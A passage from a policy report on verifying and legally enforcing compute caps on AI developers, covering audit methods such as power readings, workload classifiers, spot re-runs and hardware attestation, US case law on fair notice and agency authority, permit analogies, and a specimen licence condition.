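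**Electricity readings** are better for checking idle time, because an H100 draws far less power when idle than when busy. Running the 54 million unexplained hours at the chip's full 700 watts would use about 38 gigawatt-hours, roughly 6% of what the developer's declared work would use at full power. Accurate meters at each server might detect this extra use, but it could easily go unnoticed in a site's total bill, because cooling needs vary with the weather and most jobs don't draw full power.

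Smaller training runs would not be noticeable in the fleet's electricity use. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The example fleet could use 8.4 million kilowatt-hours a day.

### What a small error can hide

The same percentage error can hide more computing in a larger fleet. The next table assumes 40% utilisation over 90 days. The last fleet is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

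| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | FLOP hidden by a 1% error | FLOP hidden by a 5% error | Error that hides 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 33% |
| 500,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 6.5% |
| 1,743,000 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.9% |

Dean and Larsen thought auditors could achieve a 6% error. At that error, a developer with the largest fleet could hide 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP each quarter, more than three times the cap.

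A falling cap makes this much worse. After three years of the reductions proposed earlier, the cap would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 0.07% error in accounting for the largest fleet's compute would hide a run of that size. Reconciliation is unlikely to be that accurate, so the regulator would have to rely on methods that examine individual jobs or physically separate the chips that serve customers from the rest.

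### Classifying the work from outside

AI training and other computing produce different patterns in a chip's power use, memory traffic and network traffic. Software trained on these patterns can guess what a chip is doing without access to the developer's code or data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The method is inexpensive because the chips already produce most of the readings.

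That accuracy comes from settings where nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Ansari found no systematic test against users who disguise their work, and reports that accuracy falls when a customer splits training between cloud companies. Even at 95% accuracy, if the errors fell evenly across the 756 million customer-service hours, the classifier would mislabel about 38 million of them, more than half the hours a 10^26 FLOP run needs.

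Reinforcement learning poses a more basic difficulty, because generating rollouts or synthetic data uses a chip in almost the same way as answering customers. To tell them apart, the auditor has to trace where the output went by checking bills, storage and training data. Classifying workloads by chip activity is therefore useful for choosing which jobs to examine, but it is poor evidence of a breach.

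### Re-running part of the work

An auditor can test a training record by repeating part of the training. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because chips working in parallel can round numbers slightly differently, so the regulator has to set a tolerance. If the log shows 1,000 chip-hours for a segment that takes only 600 on the same hardware, the developer has to explain the other 400.

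The auditor must choose the segments at random after the developer has sent in the fingerprints of its records. The chance of finding at least one false segment is:

*chance = 1 − (1 − false share)^(segments checked)*

If 5% of the segments are false, checking 59 segments gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false one, assuming that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If 1% are false, the same chance requires checking 299. At 1,000 chip-hours each, those checks would use about 300,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $600,000, which a company of this size can afford.

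Re-running exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, including its code, data and parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore calls for a mutually trusted data centre when the parties are rival states. A domestic auditor could instead use an isolated set of the developer's own chips and leave everything on site. Buying separate hardware would cost more, since IFP puts the price of a single advanced server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack at over $3 million.

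IFP does not consider any verification technology mature, including automated spot checks. Re-running logged jobs also cannot reveal a run that the developer left out of the log.

### Reports from the chips themselves

**Hardware attestation** means that a chip produces a signed statement about what it ran. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and confirm which program it was. The AI Futures Project thinks a company would find such statements hard to fake without physically tampering with its own data centre, and considers such tampering unlikely. A regulator could use the statements to confirm that a server ran only an approved model, but they would not show whether the developer had used that model to generate training data.

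A meter that counted operations would be more useful for a training cap. Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari rates them the weakest option against a dishonest owner but suitable for domestic regulation where companies cooperate, though a capped developer may not cooperate.

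Stronger designs would put the meter in a sealed enclosure beside the chip, or build thousands of tiny security circuits into the chip itself, using less than 1% of the space on an H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that one sealed design that could be added to existing chips would take less than two years to develop and test. IFP wrote in 2026 that most promising verification technologies had not yet become working prototypes.

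A simpler physical measure is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In one proposed arrangement, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside, which can carry text but not the updates that chips exchange in training. If the developer put the chips that serve its customers behind such links, auditors could concentrate on the rest. The measure would become less effective as distributed training improves, and it would not stop those chips from generating training data.

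### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can report things that no log contains, such as undeclared chips at a supplier, and channels for them are available now. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties are harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify how a company divides its compute.

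However, nobody can measure how many breaches go unreported, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance. The method also becomes less effective as AI takes over research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing. Scher notes that this is partly offset because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo would be a bad model for such a channel. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A licence should guarantee private interviews and bar the company from asking which employees spoke.

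### Terms for the licence

**Record retention.** The developer should keep training records for as long as it uses the model or anything trained from it, and for several years afterwards. A fixed period of a year or two is too short, because the training count covers a model's whole life and can pass to its successors. The developer doesn't need to keep customers' conversations that long, because the reconciliation uses only their volume.

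Auditors need access to the model's architecture, the developer's internal messages and any employee they ask for. They should report to the regulator, which can protect trade secrets by limiting what it publishes rather than what the auditors see.

**Reporting intervals.** Quarterly reconciliation is frequent enough to check totals but far too slow to stop a run, because the example developer could perform 10^26 operations in about six days if it used its whole fleet. The regulator therefore needs job logs every day, even if it reads most of them later.

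**Missing records.** If unexplained hours carried no penalty, a developer would do better to lose a log than to submit an incriminating one. The licence should therefore count those hours against the cap unless the developer can account for them. Some records will go missing by accident, so the licence should exempt a small number of hours. That number should be fixed, because a percentage would grow with the fleet. An allowance of seven million H100-equivalent hours would be about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the cap, and should shrink as the cap falls.

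A clause might read:

> (1) The licensee must log every job on its chips and send the regulator the log, with a digital fingerprint of the supporting records, by the end of the next day. (2) It must keep all of a model's training records for as long as it uses that model or any model trained from it, and for five years afterwards. (3) The regulator's auditors may enter any site without notice, read any record and interview any employee in private. (4) Each quarter the licensee must account for all its chip-hours, and its chief executive must certify the account. (5) If more than 7 million H100-equivalent hours are unexplained after 30 days, all of them count as research. They also count as training of the licensee's newest model, unless an audit shows that the model's records are complete. (6) Destroying or falsifying a record is a separate breach.

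In the example, paragraph 5 would raise the developer's research total from 150 million hours to 204 million, well over the 160 million limit in the earlier research clause. It would also add 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP to the newest model's total, so the developer could lose that model because of a genuine logging fault. The exception is meant to prevent that loss. If the developer has kept every checkpoint, auditors can re-run random segments of training between them, and consistent results would be good evidence that the missing hours did not go into that model. The hours would still count as research, because the developer could have used them to train something else.

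## Wording a cap so that it survives a legal challenge

A developer that could lose a new model over gaps in its chip logs has a strong reason to sue. In the United States it could argue that the regulator had no power to impose the cap, that the wording gave no fair warning, that the number was arbitrary, or that the limit burdened protected speech. Good drafting helps against the last three arguments, but only Congress can give the regulator a power it lacks.

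Even a weak lawsuit could defeat a cap by delaying it. A judge may suspend an agency's order while a case proceeds, and a developer with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The statute should therefore keep the cap in force during a challenge unless the court finds that the developer will probably win.

### Whether the regulator has the power

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, forbids an agency to impose a sanction that no law authorises. For 40 years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If an AI law allowed "appropriate conditions" on a licence, a judge would decide whether a compute ceiling was one of them, and the regulator's opinion would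 not bind the court.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. The court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that authority and gave sensible reasons. An AI statute should therefore expressly authorize the regulator to limit a licensee's training compute, hardware, measured capability or deployment after finding a breach, and to define those terms by rule.

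Without such a statute, a government might turn to emergency powers. President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to impose tariffs, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them.

Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly before it hands over a power of great economic or political importance. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and the remaining three in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals overlooks this split when it cites the case to show that IEEPA is a poor basis for slowing AI.

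The comment is probably right about IEEPA, but for other reasons. A cap is not a tax, and the Act does let a president "prevent or prohibit" some transactions. But it applies only to threats that come largely from abroad, and only to property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, so it is a poor fit for an American company training a model on its own chips at home. The same comment points out that the Defense Production Act, another candidate, exists to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would be new and easy to challenge.

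Roberts' opinion contrasts IEEPA with tariff laws that set clear limits, such as one that allows a surcharge of at most 15% for at most 150 days. An AI statute could similarly state the lowest cap the regulator may impose and how long a cap may last before it must be renewed.

The regulator should issue its counting definitions as a general rule before any breach occurs. Public consultation on such a rule takes an estimated 12 to 24 months, according to the comment. A cap on a single licensee is an order about one company, which normally needs no such consultation, so the regulator could impose it quickly if the definitions already existed.

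### Whether the developer had fair warning

The leading case on fair warning is *General Electric v. EPA*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1995. A General Electric workshop rinsed toxic chemicals out of old transformers with a solvent, then distilled the solvent to reuse part of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its rules as requiring the company to burn the whole mixture, and fined it $25,000. The court accepted that EPA could read the rules this way but threw out the fine, because a company reading them in good faith could not have known that this was what EPA required. Different parts of EPA had disagreed about what the rules meant.

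An AI regulator could lose a penalty in the same way. In the earlier worked count, the developer exceeded its cap only if private synthetic data counted. If the licence did not mention such data, a court could accept the regulator's figure and still cancel the fine. The court might even reject the figure, because under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only where the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable.

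*Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity* (Mintz, 2016) found that courts had rejected too many of EPA's new rules for lack of fair notice. It adds that ambiguity also weakens the agency's position when it negotiates settlements. A capped developer's lawyers could use one undefined term in the licence to negotiate a lighter penalty for a clear breach of another term.

The easiest protection is to attach a worked example of the compute count to the licence and make it legally part of the condition. The example can use invented figures, as long as it shows how to treat rollouts, discarded data, failed runs and merged models. The regulator should also let only one office issue interpretations, so that a developer cannot quote two officials who disagree.

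Federal law generally requires an agency to give a company written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking its licence, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. A developer could argue that a cap is a partial suspension. The regulator could avoid this argument by giving notice before imposing a cap, and could freeze new training runs during the notice period if the danger justified it.

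### Whether the number is arbitrary

Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how it supports the decision. Judges expect the agency to give a reason for setting a cap near 10^26 operations, for example, and to answer serious objections, but they don't expect proof that 10^26 is better than 9 × 10^25, since any numerical limit has to fall somewhere. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution plan because EPA had probably not explained whether its limits would still make sense if some states dropped out.

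A cap is easiest to defend when it is set at a level the developer had already reached. A regulator can show that the developer was at that level when it broke its licence and should not go further until it has fixed the problems, whereas nobody can show that models become dangerous at exactly 10^26 FLOP. The banking regulators capped assets at recorded levels in much the same way.

The regulator should give separate reasons for the scheduled reductions. A cut of 24% a quarter is based on the low end of estimates of how fast methods improve. The regulator should say that it chose this rate because an overestimate would harm the developer, and should promise to review the rate. If it treated another developer differently for a similar breach, it should also explain why.

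### Whether a cap restricts speech

Some courts have treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment. A developer could argue that it prepares to speak by training a model, and that a compute cap limits what the developer can say. It would probably cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

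That tax singled out the press, while a compute cap follows a proven breach and applies regardless of the model's output. Courts usually judge rules like this by the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden speech much more than necessary. A compute or hardware cap would probably pass. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court used a similar test to uphold a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it.

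Capability and deployment caps are more exposed to free-speech challenges than compute caps. Some capability tests measure the information a model can provide, such as how to grow a pathogen, rather than what it can do, such as break into a simulated network. A ban on publishing weights looks more like censorship before publication, which courts view with great suspicion. The regulator can reduce the risk by testing what models can do rather than what they can explain where possible, never referring to opinions, and recording why any limit on information is necessary to prevent a specific physical harm.

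### How European law differs

A court in the European Union would ask whether a cap was suitable for its purpose, whether a milder measure would have worked as well, and whether the burden was out of proportion to the benefit. A European regulator should therefore record why a fine or a narrower cap would not be enough, although EU judges allow some leeway on complex technical questions. American courts do not generally require an agency to choose the mildest option.

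The EU principle of legal certainty resembles fair notice in requiring burdensome rules to be clear and their effects predictable. EU law also protects legitimate expectations, so a company that relied on a precise official assurance may be able to hold the authority to it.

### Air permits: limit the operation as well as the total

Numerical limits in US air-pollution permits have long been disputed. A new plant that could emit more than a set amount, often 250 tons of a pollutant a year, needs a demanding review before construction. A company can avoid the review by accepting a permit that keeps the plant below that amount, so EPA has to decide whether a permit's limits would actually do so.

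In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 1987), a wood-products company relied on permits that capped its emissions at 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of organic compounds a year. The judge refused to count these limits. He accepted limits on hours of operation or materials, because inspectors could check them against purchasing and production records, but thought a bare emissions total "virtually impossible to verify or enforce". The court found a violation the following year and imposed a $65,000 penalty, according to ELR's *United States v. Louisiana Pac. Corp* (1988).

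EPA turned the ruling into instructions for permit writers in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting* (Hunt and Seitz, 1989), which requires an operating limit alongside the emissions total unless the plant could not exceed the total even at full capacity. A federal appeals court later rejected EPA's insistence that only federally enforceable limits count, but whether an inspector can enforce a limit in practice is still a good question to ask about a compute cap.

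A cap of 10^26 FLOP has the same weakness as a cap in tons, because nobody sees the operations directly. Chip-hours are much easier to check. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so a licence could limit both. The hours limit cannot replace the FLOP cap, since at 50% utilisation the same hours would yield 1.25 × 10^26 operations. But if the developer disputed the count of operations, the regulator could still prove that the developer had used too many hours. Hunt and Seitz recommend writing such limits as independent conditions for this reason.

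The worked examples in EPA's guidance show that a limit can fail because its measuring period is too long. A boiler permit that allowed 8,000 hours a year did not count, while one that allowed 666 hours a month did, although the yearly totals are almost the same. With a yearly limit, the agency might have to wait many months to prove a violation. EPA allowed longer periods only for plants with unpredictable or seasonal output, and only as a rolling total, never for a calendar year. EPA's own regional staff still asked for clarification, which Rasnic (1992) gave in *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit*.

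EPA made an exception where operating limits were impractical and the plant had equipment that measured its emissions continuously. The equivalent for AI would be a tamper-resistant counter on each chip. If such counters become reliable, the regulator could drop the hours limit and enforce only the total.

Some companies obtained sham permits, accepting strict limits that they never meant to keep, so that they could start building. Hunt and Seitz give the example of a 12.5-megawatt generator designed to run constantly but permitted to run only 240 hours a year. EPA treats such a permit as void from the start. It looks for evidence of the company's real plans in loan applications, shareholder reports, sales forecasts and statements by company staff.

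A capped developer might give notice of a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP while telling investors about a model that would need three times as much compute. It could then ask for an extension halfway through the run, when stopping would waste a lot of money. A licence should let the regulator cancel its approval if the developer's own documents show that the notice was false.

### San Francisco's permit: results the holder cannot control

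In the Supreme Court case *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the city challenged two terms in the permit for a sewage plant that discharges into the Pacific. One prohibited any discharge that contributed to a violation of water-quality standards in the ocean, and the other prohibited creating pollution or a nuisance as California law defines them. Neither term specified what the city had to do to comply.

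The Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. It held that the agency must tell permit holders what to do, and cannot simply make them responsible for the quality of the water. The Clean Water Act's "permit shield" protects permit holders from penalties if they follow their permits. A term about the state of the ocean would remove that protection, because the city could obey every other term and still face enormous fines. In a separate case about another of the city's plants, the penalties sought came to $10 billion. The Court also saw no fair way to divide the blame when many plants discharge into the same water.

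The holding rests on a single statutory provision. The majority relied on the words "limitation", "implement" and "meet" in that provision, and on Congress' decision in 1972 to drop an older system that started with polluted water and worked back to find the polluter. The ruling does not prevent Congress from authorising capability caps in a new law, but it suggests how judges might read that law if it were vague. Morgan Lewis' *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority* (2025) treats the ruling as further proof that the Court will not defer to an agency's reading of its statute.

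A capability cap is closer to an ordinary discharge limit than to an end-result term. The Court had no objection to limits on the amount of a pollutant a plant discharges. Those limits apply to the plant's own output, just as a test score measures the developer's own model, whereas water quality depends on everyone's discharges. A developer could argue that a cap is still an end-result term because it states an outcome and leaves the method to the developer, but discharge limits also leave the method to the company.

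The comparison depends on the wording, as these examples show.

| Term in the licence | Resemblance to San Francisco's terms | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| The licensee's models must not contribute to catastrophic risk | Very close, because the outcome depends on users and other developers | List the safeguards the licensee must operate |
| The licensee must not train a model that scores above the limit | Partial, because it cannot predict the score | Stop training and report when a checkpoint exceeds the limit |
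| A released model must never exceed the limit in any harness | Close, because an outsider may find a better harness | Restrict the model within a set time after notice |
| The licensee must not use a model before the regulator certifies it | Slight, because it controls whether to use the model | None needed |

Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned in her dissent that taking this tool away from EPA may make it harder to issue permits at all (The Washington Times, 2025). Her concern is stronger for AI. The majority thought EPA had the expertise to tell a sewage plant what to do, but no regulator can yet list training steps that reliably keep a model below a given level of hacking ability. Requiring such a list would make capability caps unusable, but making certification a condition of use avoids this problem.

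### Reactor licences: decide in advance what error means

The operating licence of a US nuclear reactor states its maximum power in megawatts of heat. Power fluctuates and instruments are imperfect, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide when a reading above the limit is a breach.

NRC staff guidance from 1980 applied a reactor's power limit to its average power over an eight-hour shift. A reactor could exceed the limit by up to 2% for 15 minutes, or by 1% for 30 minutes, but never by more than 2%. A reactor with a limit of 3,000 megawatts that ran at 3,060 for 15 minutes would have to run about 2 megawatts below its limit for the rest of the shift to bring the average back down.

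Operators are tempted to treat such an allowance as extra capacity. In 2007 the NRC reminded them that the figure in the licence was still the limit. Under industry guidance that its staff later accepted, operators may not deliberately raise power above the limit for any length of time, but small fluctuations outside their control are tolerated. A hardware cap should make the same distinction. If a cloud company briefly assigns a developer 2,000 chips too many, the mistake can be averaged out over the quarter, but the developer should not be allowed to plan for 110,000 chips just because the licence allows that number for a day.

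The NRC deals with measurement error separately. Its rules traditionally required safety calculations to assume that the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. Since 2000, operators with more accurate instruments have been able to use a smaller margin and apply for a correspondingly higher power limit. An operator that cut its error to 0.5% could raise its limit by up to 1.5%, or 45 megawatts for the reactor in the example.

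A training cap works well if it counts the developer's possible measurement error against the limit, because the developer then has a reason to pay for better measurement. Under a 10^26 cap, a developer whose true total could be 30% above its estimate could plan for at most about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. If chip readings reduced the possible error to 2%, it could plan for 9.8 × 10^25. The regulator would not have to argue about error after a breach, since the developer would have accepted the margin in advance.

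### Precise rules and broad ones

Under a precise rule, the developer knows exactly what to avoid, and so also what it can get away with. If the cap limits "training runs", for example, the developer could split one run into several. A broad rule against "circumventing the cap" would prohibit this and any trick the drafter had not foreseen, but the developer could fairly say that it had no idea what the rule covered. Smith warned that loopholes and underspecified requirements could leave critical gaps in a licensing regime.

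Courts tolerate broader language in business regulation than in criminal law or rules about speech. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can plan ahead and ask the authorities what a rule means. It also said a rule is less vague if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

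Banking law shows how to write a narrow rule against evasion. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break a transaction into smaller ones to avoid the report. The offence covers only that method and requires intent to avoid the report, so a shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 twice a week for ordinary business reasons commits no crime.

An AI licence should name the known workarounds in precise clauses, then add a catch-all clause for arrangements whose main purpose is to obtain a model that those clauses would forbid. The kinds of evidence the EPA uses to detect sham permits would help prove that purpose, because a developer designing a workaround usually has to explain it to its engineers, lawyers or suppliers.

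The residual clause may still let a developer get one forbidden model without penalty, if the regulator cannot punish the first use of a new way around the cap. The licence can solve this by letting the regulator order the model kept in storage whatever the developer intended, but fine the developer only if it meant to evade the cap or ignored a published ruling. *General Electric* is mainly an obstacle to punishing past conduct. An order to store the model would not accuse the developer of wrongdoing, so it should be easier to defend.

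### Advance rulings and safe harbours

A developer that is unsure whether a plan complies should be able to ask the regulator. American tax authorities issue private rulings on planned transactions, and the Commerce Department gives advisory opinions on exports. Under a cap, the developer would describe the run, the data and the companies involved, and the regulator would reply within a fixed period, perhaps 15 working days. The reply would bind the regulator if the developer's facts were accurate.

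A missed deadline by the regulator should not count as approval, because a training run can produce a model that nobody can fully undo. Instead, the developer should be able to take the question straight to an independent expert. The regulator should publish each ruling with confidential details removed, which would give other developers notice and make it harder for it to favour one company.

A developer that could have asked the regulator but chose not to would have a much weaker claim that it lacked fair warning. A developer could abuse the system by submitting dozens of slightly different plans to find the limits of the rule, so the regulator should be free to refuse hypothetical questions and to answer similar ones together.

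**A safe harbour**, such as the permit shield, protects a developer that follows stated steps, even if something later goes wrong. It makes a strict cap easier to defend because the developer can be sure of avoiding a penalty. But a developer might follow every step and still produce a dangerous model, and a permanent shield would then leave the regulator unable to act.

EPA's policy for sewage systems like San Francisco's calls for a clause that lets the agency reopen and change a permit if the required measures fail to protect the water. The Supreme Court mentioned this clause without objection. An AI regulator could likewise change the terms for later runs, or restrict an existing model, without fining the developer for having followed the old terms. A developer that falsifies its records should lose this protection from fines.

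### Settling technical disputes

Even the best wording will leave some disagreements. For example, the two formulas for training compute can put the same run on opposite sides of a cap. A court could take a year to choose between them, and the run would have ended long before then.

The licence can set the method for settling disputes over the compute figure before anyone knows which side it will favour. It might rank readings from the chips first, then the hardware formula, then the model formula. An expert from a published panel would have ten working days to apply the ranking, and the higher figure would apply until then. If a run on 50,000 H100s had to stop for those two weeks, the idle chips would cost about $34 million at $2 per chip per hour. The developer could reduce that cost by using the chips for other permitted work, and could avoid most disputes by keeping good records.

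The regulator should issue the final decision itself, even if it nearly always adopts the expert's finding. Otherwise, a developer might claim that Congress had unlawfully given government power to a private person. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim partly because the agency kept control over the private company that advised it. The regulator should also make the final decision when it relies on testers to measure a model's capability.

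A licence also needs a rule for fines during a dispute. The majority in the San Francisco case worried that liability could reach "astronomical proportions" before a court resolved a challenge. The licence could stop daily fines from accumulating during a timely challenge, provided the developer obeys the cap until the court decides.

### A specimen condition

The following condition is an illustration with invented figures, and it has not been tested in court. It assumes a statute that authorises caps after a breach. Its schedules would contain the detailed rules on counting, testing and access described in earlier sections.

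1. **Basis.** "The regulator imposes this condition under the licensing statute because of the breach described in the attached decision, which gives reasons for every figure below."
 *Dispute prevented:* whether the regulator had the power and explained its numbers.

2. **Compute.** "The licensee must not cause any model's training compute to exceed 10^26 operations, counted as in the worked example in Schedule A. The limit falls by 24% every three months. A new model must meet the limit in force when its training ends."
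 *Dispute prevented:* which operations count, and whether each reduction is a new penalty.

3. **Runs.** "The licensee must give 30 days' notice of any run above 10^24 operations and must not exceed the chip-hours the regulator approves for it. Approval is void if the licensee knew the notice was false."
 *Dispute prevented:* whether the regulator can prove a breach without an exact count of operations.

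4. **Hardware.** "The licensee's AI hardware must not exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents on average over any quarter, or 110,000 at any time. The licensee must not plan to exceed the lower figure."
 *Dispute prevented:* whether a brief, accidental excess is a breach.

5. **Capability.** "The licensee must not use or release a new model, except for approved testing, until the regulator certifies it under Schedule B. An inconclusive test is not a pass."
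 *Dispute prevented:* whether the licence punishes the developer for a result it could not predict.

6. **Related companies.** "Anything done by an affiliate, or by anyone acting for the licensee, counts as done by the licensee."
 *Dispute prevented:* whether a separate company may train the model instead.

7. **Records.** "The licensee must keep the records in Schedule C. If more than 7 million H100-equivalent hours in a quarter are unexplained after 30 days, all of them count as training of its newest model at 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, unless an audit shows that the model's records are complete."
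 *Dispute prevented:* who bears the loss when evidence is missing.

8. **Evasion.** "The licensee must not make an arrangement whose main purpose is to obtain a model that clauses 2 to 5 would forbid. The regulator may order the licensee to store any model obtained by a route those clauses do not cover. It may fine the licensee only for having that purpose or for ignoring a published ruling."
 *Dispute prevented:* whether a broad rule against workarounds is too vague to enforce.

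9. **Rulings.** "The regulator must answer a complete question about a planned activity within 15 working days. A licensee that gives accurate facts and follows the answer commits no breach. The regulator may change the answer for later activities."
 *Dispute prevented:* whether the developer could have known what the rules required.

10. **Technical disagreements.** "An expert from the published panel must report on any disputed count or test within ten working days, using the order of evidence in Schedule A. The stricter result applies until the regulator decides."
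 *Dispute prevented:* whether training may continue while the two sides argue about the measurement.

11. **Survival and release.** "Each clause applies even if a court sets another aside. The condition ends when the licensee passes the release test in Schedule D."
 *Dispute prevented:* whether one successful challenge removes the whole cap, and whether the cap is in fact permanent.
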